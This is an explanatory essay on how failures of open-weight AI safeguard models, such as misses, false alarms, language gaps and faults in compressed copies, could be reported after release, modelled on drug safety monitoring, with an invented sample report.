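# Reporting failures of open-weight AI safety models after release: lessons from drug safety monitoring

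## Open-weight safeguard models and the drug safety system they are compared with

A safeguard model is an AI model that judges whether content breaks a safety policy, a written set of rules about what a service allows. Online platforms use safeguard models to check what their users post, and companies that offer chatbots use them to check both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Many safeguard models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Meta released Llama Guard in 2023, and OpenAI, Mistral, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others now have their own. Part of the demand comes from companies that build on open models. A closed model that its owner serves over the internet usually comes with content filters, as François, Péran and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, while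 a company that runs an open model has to find its own.

Safeguard models make two kinds of error. A miss is harmful content that the model passes as acceptable, and a false alarm is acceptable content that it flags. False alarms predate modern AI. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) recounts how a profanity filter stopped residents of Scunthorpe, in England, from signing up for the internet service AOL in 1996 because the town's name contains a four-letter profanity. Developers test for both errors before they release a model, but no test set covers every language, subject and set of house rules that other people will later use it with. After release, the errors happen where the deployer, the organisation that runs the model in its own product, is using it, and the developer learns of them mainly when someone reports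 them.

Medicine has long had a similar problem. Some of a drug's harms appear only after doctors give it to far more people than the company tested it on. Since the 1960s, regulators have collected and examined reports of such harms, a practice known as pharmacovigilance.

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight safeguard model, "Model A", that catches messages about self-harm in English but misses many of them in Portuguese. A Portuguese-language forum downloads the model and starts using it. Some weeks later, a volunteer moderator finds a teenager's message about self-harm that the model had passed as acceptable. The developer is in another country and does not know that the forum exists.

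### From policy and content to a decision

A traditional safeguard model is a classifier trained on thousands of texts that people have labeled safe or unsafe under a fixed policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier never receives the policy itself. It infers the boundary between safe and unsafe from the labeled examples, so changing the policy requires retraining.

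OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on 29 October 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The deployer gives the model a policy and the content to check against it. The policy can be anything the deployer writes. A gaming forum might describe which posts about cheating it forbids, and a review site might describe what a fake review looks like. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then states a conclusion. In the set-up described in Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the policy is entered as the standing instruction, with a short addition that makes the reply end with the word VIOLATION or SAFE so that software can act on the last word alone.

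The deployer decides what happens next. It may block the post, queue it for a human moderator, show the writer a crisis line, or do nothing. OpenAI states that developers decide "how, if at all" to use the model's conclusions. A harmful message can therefore reach readers even when the model flags it correctly.

Other models return a number where gpt-oss-safeguard returns an argument. Shieldstral, a small model of 3 billion parameters from the French company Mistral, checks text and images. Ponak, in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, describes the three parts of each request: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, one yes-or-no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the content itself. The model produces a single word, yes or no, and the useful output is how strongly it leans to one or the other. The model card, the page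 of documentation that accompanies a release, gives the calculation. In Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* it is

score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.3, with the remainder spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. Mistral's sample code flags anything above 0.5. A deployer that has grown tired of false alarms might raise the threshold to 0.7, and the same message would then pass. Nothing about the model has changed, yet a user of that platform would see a miss.

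Safeguard models beyond these two vary widely. PolicyLM-1.7B, contributed by the company Musubi in October 2026, scores text from 0 to 1 for several categories in one pass and is fast enough for live chat. CoPE-B-A4B, from the company Zentropi, gives a binary answer without reasoning. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, describes how the Llama Guard models sort prompts and replies by a predefined list of risk categories. It also covers NVIDIA's NemotronGuard, Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, WildGuard from the research institute Ai2, and PolyGuard, which works in 17 languages. Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, has built a guardrail solely to flag chatbot responses that could give harmful guidance about suicide or handle a young person at risk without due care. Developers can adjust its tolerance for misses and for false alarms, according to ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail*.

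Large deployers often chain several of these models together. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to flag content in areas such as biology and self-harm, then passes that content to a slower reasoning model, because reasoning over everything would take too much compute. The reasoning model never receives content that the classifiers fail to flag, so when the system misses something, the error may have come from the classifiers.

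The gpt-oss-safeguard models often make errors in published tests. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, against 52.2% for OpenAI's in-house tool. These scores understate the models' accuracy on any single policy, because one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would score only 48%. On ToxicChat, a public set of real questions to a chatbot, the two models reached F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged items that are harmful and the share of harmful items that the model flags.

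There is less evidence on how the models perform across languages. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but it used translated exam questions in a chat setting and notes that the results do not directly assess classification under a policy. The larger model at its highest reasoning setting scored 84.6% in Portuguese and 60.2% in Yoruba. Mistral lists Portuguese among Shieldstral's twelve languages and warns that reliability varies between languages, but its model card gives only one figure for each multilingual benchmark, with no breakdown by language. A fault like that of the invented Model A could go unnoticed in such an average.

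Models that accept any policy add a further difficulty, because nobody can test them in advance against policies that have not been written yet. Ponak points out that such a model may do well on a benchmark because its built-in judgement happens to agree with the tester's rules, and then fail when a deployer's rules differ from it.

A moderator who finds that a model like gpt-oss-safeguard has missed a violation can read its written reasoning and attach it to a complaint. OpenAI cautions that this reasoning may contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy in force, so it is best treated as a clue to the cause of an error. Most safeguard models do not explain their judgements, and only three of the guardrail models that *TRACE* evaluated do so.

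### The ROOST Model Community

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), an American non-profit that publishes free software for moderation teams, already brings the users of these models together with their makers. It worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard and launched the ROOST Model Community on the day the model was released. The community has since added Shieldstral, CoPE-B, PolicyLM, Mila's guardrail and several tools from the gaming platform Roblox.

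The community runs a discussion board, a chat server and regular office hours where model makers answer questions. Members also share "policy packs", ready-made policies that a small platform can adopt. Those listed by ROOST include a set on teen safety from OpenAI and one on terrorist and violent extremist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. In October 2026 ROOST and Musubi invited practitioners to a workshop to run a policy of their own through several models and see where the results differed.

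Feedback through this channel has changed at least one product, Roblox's Sentinel, which adds up weak warning signs across many messages from one user to detect the grooming of children. ROOST reports that, after comments from the community, Roblox made version 2.0 easier to install, added a way for teams to test it against their own labelled data, and let reviewers see why a case was flagged. OpenAI commits in its model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, to incorporating user feedback in future releases.

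These practices are typical of a good user group. The Sentinel changes addressed requests about installation and testing, which engaged deployers know to make. A missed message in Portuguese is harder to raise at office hours because the forum's operators may never have heard of ROOST. The ROOST community's GitHub page offers trusted models, implementation help and a way to contact model creators, but not a systematic count of failures.

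### What a developer loses on release

When a company serves a model from its own computers, it receives every request, so it can keep logs, look for problems and replace the model overnight. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that others run. According to OpenAI's help page, the company does not receive or process what users send to its open-weight models on their own machines, unless they choose to share it or use one of its managed hosting partners. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss for the most capable general-purpose models: developers can no longer monitor deployments or trace a particular misuse to its source. The paper is mainly concerned with malicious use, but developers are equally unable to monitor an honest forum that runs a faulty filter.

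Developers can still see how many times a model is downloaded, but this is a poor guide to how much it is used. Most publish on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts requests on its own servers and receives no information from the user's side. Its standard figures do not separate one downloader from another, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, though a customer on the top business plan can buy anonymised logs as an extra. The page for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model has shown 5,595 downloads in a month, and the page for Shieldstral 166. Either number could include both a student who tried the model once and a platform that screens ten million posts a day with it. An automated system that downloads the files again each night would count thirty times in a month. Drug regulators need to know exposure,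 meaning how much people use a product, to turn a count of reports into a rate. They can at least estimate it from sales and prescriptions, but the developer of an open-weight safeguard model has no comparable data.

The Apache 2.0 licence, under which OpenAI and Mistral released their models, lets anyone modify the weights and redistribute the changed copy, called a derivative. Shieldstral soon had several derivatives. The firm Montevive published *Shieldstral 1.0 3B ONNX*, which stores most of the model's parameters in 4 bits each to save space and leaves out the part that handles images. Another group, litert-community, published *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, which is converted to run entirely on a phone or tablet. Mistral's own model card includes instructions for compressing the model and mentions a trade-off between size and performance. A compressed copy can therefore miss a message that the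 original would catch, and a moderator who complains about "Shieldstral" may be running any of these versions without knowing which.

A developer also cannot take a release back. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST welcomed gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", and this does reassure a small platform that no supplier can switch off its filter. But Tse and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can repair it for everyone at once, whereas a repair to an open-weight model works only where downstream developers install it. The developer of the invented Model A could publish a corrected version tomorrow, and the Portuguese-language forum might still run the old one for years.

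One advantage of permanence is that an outsider with a suitable computer can still examine the faulty version long after a failure. François and colleagues count this kind of independent scrutiny among the main ways openness can improve safety. A hosted model, by contrast, may change without notice, and the update can erase the evidence for a complaint.

### Pharmacovigilance

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after approval in order to find, assess and prevent harmful effects. It exists because the clinical trials that come before approval are too small and too selective to find everything. A new drug has typically been through trials with somewhere between several hundred and several thousand participants. If a harm strikes a fraction p of those who take the drug, the chance that a trial with n participants includes at least one case is

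1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a harm affects one person in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case, so it will probably show none. The company would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and a single case would be hard to distinguish from coincidence. Once a million people take the drug, about a hundred of them will suffer the harm.

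Who takes part in a drug trial matters as much as how many people do. Trials have commonly left out pregnant women, children and people with several illnesses, and they tend to last months, while patients may take the drug for years.

The modern drug safety system grew out of the thalidomide case. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In 1961, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney independently linked it to severe limb malformations in newborns. The company withdrew the drug in West Germany that November. By then, it had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, according to the usual estimate. Doctors in many places had seen such births, but no authority was responsible for collecting their observations. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for reports from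 doctors in 1964, and the World Health Organization began an international programme with ten countries in 1968.

Thalidomide's harm was common among women who took it in the critical weeks of early pregnancy, so the arithmetic of rare harms does not apply to it. The company had not studied that group. The invented Model A is therefore more like thalidomide than like a drug that causes a one-in-10,000 reaction. A developer can run a safeguard model on a million test messages for a modest sum, so sample size is seldom the obstacle. The problem is what the test messages leave out. They may lack Portuguese messages about self-harm, just as the early studies of thalidomide lacked pregnant women.

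The system that grew up afterwards works as a cycle. It starts with a spontaneous report, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient chooses to report a suspected problem. Many people who notice a problem never report it. Staff at a regulator or drug company then triage the reports, checking whether each one is usable, looking for duplicates and deciding how urgent it is. Analysts search the accumulated reports for a signal, which is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to justify investigation. Many signals come to nothing. Specialists assess a signal by reading the individual cases, considering other explanations such as the illness itself, and looking for evidence elsewhere, for example in hospital records. If the link holds up, the regulator or company acts, for example by adding a warning to the label, writing to doctors, restricting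 the drug to certain patients or, rarely, taking it off the market. Analysts then use new reports to check whether the action helped.

For the invented Model A, the moderator might start the cycle by reporting the missed message, with the model version and the forum's policy. Someone checks that the forum had switched the filter on. Two more reports arrive from a school platform in Brazil, which is enough for a signal. A tester runs several hundred Portuguese messages through the model and compares the results with those for English. The developer then adds a warning to the model card and starts work on a new version.

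### Where the two systems match

Each role in that story has a counterpart in medicine. One is the licence holder, the company with official permission to sell a drug. This kind of licence differs from a software licence such as Apache 2.0, in which the developer grants permission to everyone else.

| Drug safety | Safeguard models | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Model version | The product that a report has to identify |
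| Prescriber | Deployer | Selects the product and settles how to use it: the dose in one case, the policy and threshold in the other |
| Patient | Affected user | Bears the harm when the product fails |
| Licence holder | Developer | Makes the product and knows most about how to change it |
| Product label | Model card | Sets out intended uses and known limits |

The match fails in four places:

- A tester can often rerun a model failure on the same input, while no doctor can safely repeat a patient's reaction at will.
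- Attackers read published reports, and an account of what a model misses can serve them as instructions.
- Derivatives abound, so one model name may cover many products that behave differently.
- Drug law obliges the licence holder to collect reports and act on them, and no open-weight licence obliges anyone to do either.

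## What counts as a failure worth reporting

A safeguard model's verdict is wrong only in relation to a policy, whereas a patient's rash is an adverse event whatever the doctor intended. For example, a support forum for bereaved parents may want to allow a message that a children's game has to block. A workable definition of a failure is therefore a verdict that differs from what the policy requires, or no usable verdict, on content the deployer gave the model to check.

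A failure can be worth reporting even if it has harmed nobody. A flaw is a condition or behaviour that allows a policy violation, while an incident is a real event in which harm, loss or a violation occurred. If the moderator of the invented forum had found Model A's weakness in Portuguese through testing, before any teenager wrote in, that flaw would still have deserved a report. A successful deliberate attack on a safeguard model is also worth reporting, though its details should go through a private channel.

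### Misses and false alarms

Developers usually publish error rates, but a reporting system receives counts, and similar rates can produce very different counts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a current open-weight model that missed 6.4% of the harmful items and flagged 5.4% of the safe ones in XSTest-R, a set of chatbot replies. Because 82.5% of the replies were safe, those rates produced about 5 misses and 20 false alarms. The imbalance would be far greater on a live platform. If one message in a thousand were harmful and the same rates held, a million messages would yield about 64 misses and 54,000 false alarms. Reports of every false alarm would overwhelm the system, so it makes sense to collect misses individually and false alarms as patterns, with a few examples.

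The rates depend heavily on the test. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in 13 language settings, including Portuguese, built from each place's official rules on AI. It contains plain requests, requests in formal professional wording, and borderline chatbot replies. The table gives results for three of the models tested.

| Model | Plain requests missed | Formal requests missed | Replies missed | Safe plain requests flagged |
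|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 6% | 28% | 56% | 27% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70% | 84% | 97% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 56% | 96% | 97% | 6% |

These figures overstate how well gpt-oss-safeguard compares with the other two models. Zhao and colleagues gave it the rule that each item might break, while the other two used their own built-in categories, which were never meant to cover every national rule on AI. Many of their "misses" are therefore differences in policy.

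The same gpt-oss-safeguard-20b flagged almost none of the safe requests in formal wording, but in *Exstill* (2026) it flagged 90.5% of OR-Bench hard-1k, a set of a thousand harmless prompts that look toxic. Qwen3Guard models flagged between 72.7% and 82.2% of them, and two models developed in *Exstill* flagged 7.2% and 14.9%. *Poly-Guard* (2025), by contrast, found that safeguard models generally tolerate misses to avoid false alarms. On eight image test sets in *PGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4's F1 scores ranged from 0.129 to 0.779. Because results vary this much, a developer can act on a report that a model flags too much only if it includes the content flagged and the policy applied.

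### Unstable answers

Moderators sometimes find that a model passes a message it flagged an hour earlier. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, looked for the causes by training 180 small text classifiers and running each on the same texts under many conditions. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave scores identical to the last bit, but changing the amount of padding changed about 10% of the predicted labels. Padding is filler that software adds so that a model can process messages of different lengths together, so a classifier with this fault might flag a message on its own and pass it alongside a longer one. The fault comes from one way of numbering word positions, and a newer model, Qwen3, showed no label changes in the same test. Lower numerical precision had a smaller effect on labels, changing about 1% of them in one type of classifier, but it could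 change scores substantially, which matters to a deployer that has set its own threshold.

Small changes in wording can reverse a safety model's verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six open-weight models from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families on chatbot replies and on paraphrases that kept their meaning. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for 36% to 75% of the replies a model had confidently called unsafe, depending on the model, but for no more than 0.8% of those it had confidently called safe. This measure is harsh, because a single reversal is enough to count, and the six models are no longer new. Still, the asymmetry means that rewording mostly turns correct flags into misses. It also means that a moderator who rewords a missed message may report something the model would have caught.

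### Languages and dialects

A failure in another language doesn't show that a safeguard model works better in English. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), ShieldGemma-27B flagged 6% of prompts asking for misinformation in English, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. But a model that passes 94% of the English prompts is probably not checking for misinformation at all, which matters more than the gap between languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of general chat models in ten languages and found that 22 were less safe in English than in languages with little training data. Some of the apparent failures in other languages came from badly translated test prompts. The study measured whether chat models refused requests, which is a different task from classification, but its results are a good reason to report the message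 that failed and hold off on a diagnosis such as "bad at Portuguese" until someone has tested it.

For most safeguard models, nobody outside the developer can look up how well the model scores in a particular language. *BabelSafe* covers Portuguese, but it reports scores by language only for its own model, BabelGuard-7B.

Many people mix languages when they write. Singaporeans mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes moderation systems as still weak on such text. In *Indi-RomCoM* (2026), most general models scored below 50% at detecting toxicity in a mix of English and Indian languages typed in Roman letters. A reporting form that only lists single languages would not record that the text was mixed.

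False alarms are the better-documented error with dialects. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Part of the bias came from the data's labellers, who called fewer such tweets offensive once they knew the likely dialect. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports that dialect also causes image generators' safety filters to fail.

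### Misread policies

Models that accept any policy can misapply it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty and asked models to name exactly the rules that each conversation broke. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest had a similar structure but used invented concepts that no model could have seen in training. On the full policies, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was exactly right in 38.6% of cases at the easiest level, 2.0% at the next and 0.2% at the hardest. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 scored 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%.

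The scoring is strict, and a forum that needs only a yes or a no would see fewer errors. When the researchers gave gpt-oss-safeguard one rule at a time, along with any exceptions to it, its scores rose to 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0%. The model could handle most of the exceptions it had seemed unable to understand, as long as it did not have to find them among 29 rules. The smaller version also refused to answer in 4.0% of cases, which the accuracy figures leave out. If a deployer's software lets a message through when the model refuses to answer, the result is a miss.

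A model's verdict may also depend too little on the policy. *LPG* (2026) took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule, and checked whether the verdict changed to safe, as it should have. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to follow custom rules, changed its verdict only 36% of the time. Shuffling the rules, which should have made no difference, changed about 13% of its verdicts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests whether a model follows the policy for images by showing it one picture under two policies that call for opposite decisions. The developer therefore needs the report to include the policy text as the model received it, with the rules in the same order, not just a mention of "our self-harm policy".

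### Derivatives and running software

A derivative can fail where the original works, and even harmless training data can ruin a safeguard model. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, further trained three safeguard models on 2,000 harmless examples of general instructions and answers. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful test prompts before this training and none afterwards, when its output became incoherent rather than helpful. The 85% should not be taken as a general estimate, because the test used only 20 prompts and looked for refusal phrases, although a safeguard model's job is to return a verdict.

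Compression is less predictable. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested five methods on a Google chat model. Four of them changed the model's share of safe answers by less than one percentage point, but with the fifth, 99.8% of its answers were invalid. A developer would learn very little from a report form that listed a model as "compressed" without naming the method.

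Even an unaltered model file can behave differently depending on the inference engine, the software that loads the weights and runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the engine, keeping weights, prompts and hardware constant. One model's score on school mathematics fell from 78.5% to 61.9%, and its vulnerability to harmful prompts varied by 8.9 points. Several other models barely changed. All the models tested were general ones, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on safeguard models. Safeguard models that reason before they answer are probably more affected by the choice of engine than those that return a single word, because an early difference can alter everything the model writes afterwards.

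### Model error, bad policy or bad integration

Suppose the invented forum's policy had told Model A to flag "posts that encourage self-harm". A teenager's message about hurting herself doesn't encourage others to do the same, so the model would be correct not to flag it, even though the moderator would rightly be appalled that it got through. The fault would be in the policy, which only the forum can correct. If the developer treated this as a model error and retrained Model A to flag such messages anyway, the model would become worse at following everyone else's policies.

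For a model with fixed categories, such as Llama Guard, the developer writes the policy, so complaints about the policy should go to the developer. The developer can record them as requests for a different rule without counting them as errors.

Often the policy is unclear. Zhao and colleagues had ten people judge each item in a sample against an explicit rule. Individual judgements matched the benchmark's label 88.1% of the time for plain requests but only 72.6% for chatbot replies. So one moderator's conviction that the model was wrong is weak evidence in a borderline case. A quick check is to show two colleagues the rule and the content without the model's verdict. If they disagree with each other, the forum's policy has a problem.

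Bad integration is a fault in how a system connects a sound model to a sound policy. The forum's software might cut off the end of long messages before passing them to the model, apply a threshold meant for another model, or never send private messages to the filter. François and colleagues argue that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. A reporter who sees only the final result cannot easily tell which part failed.

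*SafePyramid* provides a case that is hard to classify. If a forum gives the model all 29 rules at once and gets poor results, the model may be weak or the set-up careless. It seems fairest to judge by what the developer told deployers. If the developer advised them in the model card to check one rule at a time, the forum ignored the instructions. If the developer invited them to write whatever policy they like, it should hear about the failure. A reporter need not settle this before sending a report, as long as the report includes enough information for someone else to do so.

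### The minimum content of a report

*"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022) lists the four elements that oblige a drug company to prepare a report for the US Food and Drug Administration: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspect product and an adverse reaction. A patient can be identifiable without being named, since an age or initials can be enough to show that the patient exists and to help staff recognise a second report about the same person.

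The reporter carries over directly, since someone has to answer questions later, but the other elements need adapting. A model's name doesn't describe it well enough, whereas a drug's name and strength do for most purposes. An adverse reaction is recognisably bad in itself, but a model's verdict can only be judged wrong against a policy. The patient has no exact counterpart, because a flaw may have affected nobody. Instead, the particular piece of content ties the report to one real case.

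| Drug report | Safeguard model report | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable reporter | A reporter whom staff can contact | To ask for what is missing |
| Suspect product | The exact model file and its settings | Copies and engines differ |
| Identifiable patient | The policy used and the content checked, or a safe description of it | To fix the case and the standard for judging it |
| Adverse reaction | The observed output and the expected output | To state what went wrong |

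The most reliable way to identify a file is by its checksum, a short string that a standard program computes from the file's contents and that changes if the contents change. Settings include the threshold, the reasoning level, the compression method, and the engine with its version. Kasa and colleagues showed that identical settings can reproduce a score exactly, which gives investigators a much better starting point than doctors have.

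A volunteer moderator will not know the checksum, so strictly enforcing the minimum would exclude most reports from the people who see failures first. In medicine, a report must include other relevant information beyond the four required elements where it is available, and staff follow up to obtain what is missing. For safeguard models, the deployer's software would ideally fill in the file and settings automatically, leaving the moderator to say what happened. If only the model's name is known, it is better to keep the report and mark it incomplete than to reject it. Ball and Dal Pan add that the free-text account often contains valuable information missing from the coded fields, so the form should leave room for one.

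### Serious and expected

How a company handles a drug report also depends on whether the reaction was "serious" and whether it was "expected". A reaction is serious if it results in death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect, or another event that doctors consider medically important. By this definition, a severe headache is usually not serious, but a modest allergic reaction that puts someone in hospital is. A reaction is expected if the prescribing information already mentions it. In the United States, companies have 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected.

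Outcomes are a poor guide to how serious a safeguard model's failure is, because moderators seldom learn what happened to the person who wrote a message. When the outcome is unknown, the failure can be judged by the message's content. Missing a message would count as serious if it concerned a danger to life, the sexual abuse of a child or a credible threat of violence, whatever happened next. Some false alarms are also serious, such as blocking a message that asks for help.

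If we treat the model card like a drug's prescribing information, a failure is expected when the card warns of it. OpenAI cautions that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can be hallucinated, so an invented rule in that reasoning is an expected failure. OpenAI also states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better than the model, but that statement is too general to make any particular error expected.

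Under American drug rules, if a label mentions only raised liver enzymes, a report of dying liver tissue counts as unexpected because it is more severe than the label suggests. By the same logic, a developer who lists Portuguese as a supported language on a model card and adds that reliability varies between languages has not disclosed that the model misses messages about self-harm in Portuguese. Without such a rule, a developer could make every failure expected by writing "the model may make mistakes". A failure also has to be compared with the card for the file that produced it. Failing to check a picture is expected of Montevive's text-only copy of Shieldstral, but not of Mistral's original.

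### A sample report

The following report is invented, as are Model A, the forum and every figure in it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Volunteer moderator, Portuguese-language forum; reachable through the forum's safety mailbox |
| Date of failure | 12 October 2026, 22:40, Lisbon time |
| Model file | Model A, version 1.2, downloaded from the developer's page; not compressed or retrained; checksum attached |
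| Settings | Engine vLLM 0.11.0; 16-bit precision; one message per request; flag at a score of 0.5 or above |
| Policy | Full text attached. Rule 4: "Flag any message in which the writer says they are harming themselves or intend to, even indirectly." |
| Content | Text message in European Portuguese, 31 words; original withheld |
| Reworded example | "Voltei a magoar-me de propósito e ninguém sabe." ("I have started hurting myself on purpose again and nobody knows.") |
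| Observed output | Original message: 0.18, passed. Reworded example: 0.21, passed |
| Expected output | Flag under rule 4; two other moderators agreed without seeing the verdict |
| Consequence | Message visible for nine hours; a moderator then contacted the writer and gave details of a crisis line; no injury known |
| Serious? | Yes: possible danger to life |
| Expected? | No: the model card lists Portuguese as supported and mentions no weakness on self-harm |
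| Other information | The log shows that the filter was on and received the whole message. An English translation of the example scored 0.94 |

The forum's technical volunteer supplied the file and settings, and the moderator supplied the rest. The English score suggests that language is the cause but does not prove it, because translation also changes the wording, and a change in wording alone can reverse a verdict. A tester would need many more messages to separate the effects of language and wording.

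### Illegal and private material

The invented moderator withheld the original message, and the law sometimes requires this. Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in most countries, and wanting to improve a filter is generally no defence. Sending such an image to a developer would be a further offence and would expose the developer's staff to prosecution. The deployer should first follow its legal duties, which for American platforms include reporting to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Its report on the model should then contain no copy, link or recreated example, but it can give the category of content, the rule, the settings, the score and an internal case number. Only an organisation that may lawfully hold such material can repeat the test. Britain also criminalises the possession of some material useful to terrorists, so a reporter who is unsure whether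 content is legal to hold or share should describe it and attach nothing.

A moderator may be able to report a failure on a private message without sharing the message itself. A message about self-harm, for example, contains information about a person's health, which European data protection law gives extra protection, and the writer may be a child. Removing the name is seldom enough if the message mentions a school or an unusual event. The moderator can instead write a new message with the same kind of content and run it through the same model under the same settings. This test is essential because the rewording may have removed the failure along with the personal details. If the model also fails on the new message, that message can go into the report in place of the original.

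If no safe version reproduces the failure, the deployer can keep the original under its own privacy rules, for as long as they allow, and offer to run tests for the developer. A checksum of the message is not a safe substitute for the text, because someone who suspects what a short message said, or whose phone number it contained, can compute checksums of likely versions until one matches.

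## Where failures are reported now

The invented moderator has a complete report about Model A and now needs somewhere to send it. In American drug safety this step is easy. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) give MedWatch, the reporting system for medicines, as an example of one main system with different formats for different kinds of reporter. Safeguard models have no equivalent. The moderator could try the developer's pages and forms, a bug bounty, a security agency or a public database of AI incidents, but most of these are meant for other kinds of problems.

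### What OpenAI tells its users to do

OpenAI spells out where to take problems with its open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss-safeguard a useful test case. As of June 2026, OpenAI directed users to five places:

- the model's page on Hugging Face, for questions and tips
- OpenAI's GitHub repository, for reproducible bugs in its sample code for running the models
- the makers of other inference engines, such as vLLM, for problems with those engines
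- OpenAI's Report Content form, for content generated by a gpt-oss model that breaks OpenAI's policies
- the ROOST Model Community, for test results and feedback on the models

There is no dedicated channel for reporting a wrong verdict from gpt-oss-safeguard. The Report Content form covers what a model writes. When gpt-oss-safeguard passes a harmful message, a forum user wrote the harmful text, and the model's own output, "SAFE", doesn't break OpenAI's rules. The remaining option is the ROOST Model Community, where OpenAI also sends readers of the model card. ROOST asks members to post feedback on models in its discussions and to use GitHub issues for suggestions about the community itself. Its instructions mention no required fields, so members decide whether to include the policy or the model version.

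These directions also require users to know which part of their system failed. If gpt-oss-safeguard misses a message, the fault could be in the weights, the sample code or vLLM, and faults in each are reported to a different place. OpenAI describes open-weight deployments as "self-managed and self-serviced" and offers no help with debugging them. A doctor, by contrast, can report a suspected reaction without working out whether the drug caused it.

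OpenAI takes part in the ROOST community. By 26 March 2026, ludovic-openai had posted a set of policies for protecting teenagers there, under the title *OpenAI's Teen Safety Policy Pack*, and OpenAI had invited feedback on them through the same channel. The post had no replies on that date, though it may have been only days old. ROOST also thanks OpenAI's team for answering questions about the model's performance at a hackathon. A deployer who joins the community can therefore reach the people who made the model, but nothing obliges OpenAI to investigate a particular miss.

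### Discussion pages and issue trackers

Models on Hugging Face normally have a community page, where anyone with an account can start a thread or propose a change to the files. GitHub, where many developers keep their code, has a similar list of "issues" for each project. Posts on either site need little more than a title and some text, and everyone can read them, which helps other deployers with the same problem.

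This has worked well in some of the older threads about Meta's Llama Guard models. In 2024, MarktHart reported in *Given example code results in S1* that the example code on the Llama Guard 2 page wrongly returned the category for violent crimes. MarktHart listed the graphics card and the versions of four pieces of software, and said the verdict was correct at 16-bit precision. Meta reproduced the error and traced it to how the example built the model's input. The Hugging Face team then fixed the example.

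In a vaguer complaint, *Seems not working correctly?*, jamie-de wrote that a Llama Guard 3 model was letting through requests such as how to make bombs. After someone from Meta asked for examples, jamie-de realised they had caused the problem by not applying the template, the fixed layout that the model's input should follow. Without that exchange, anyone counting complaints would have recorded this one as a dangerous miss by the model.

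Other failures are never reported on the original developer's page. Baharababah's *Llama Guard 1B Model Predictions After Quantization*, from March 2025 or earlier, compares Meta's smallest Llama Guard 3 model with compressed copies published by other people. The original labelled some inputs safe and others unsafe. The copies labelled everything unsafe with the original tokenizer, the component that splits text into the pieces a model reads, and everything safe with their own. Baharababah posted the comparison on a page belonging to the maker of one of the copies, where Meta had no particular reason to look. The post's opening line also calls the model "Llama-Guard-3B", although the title and file names show that it was the 1B version.

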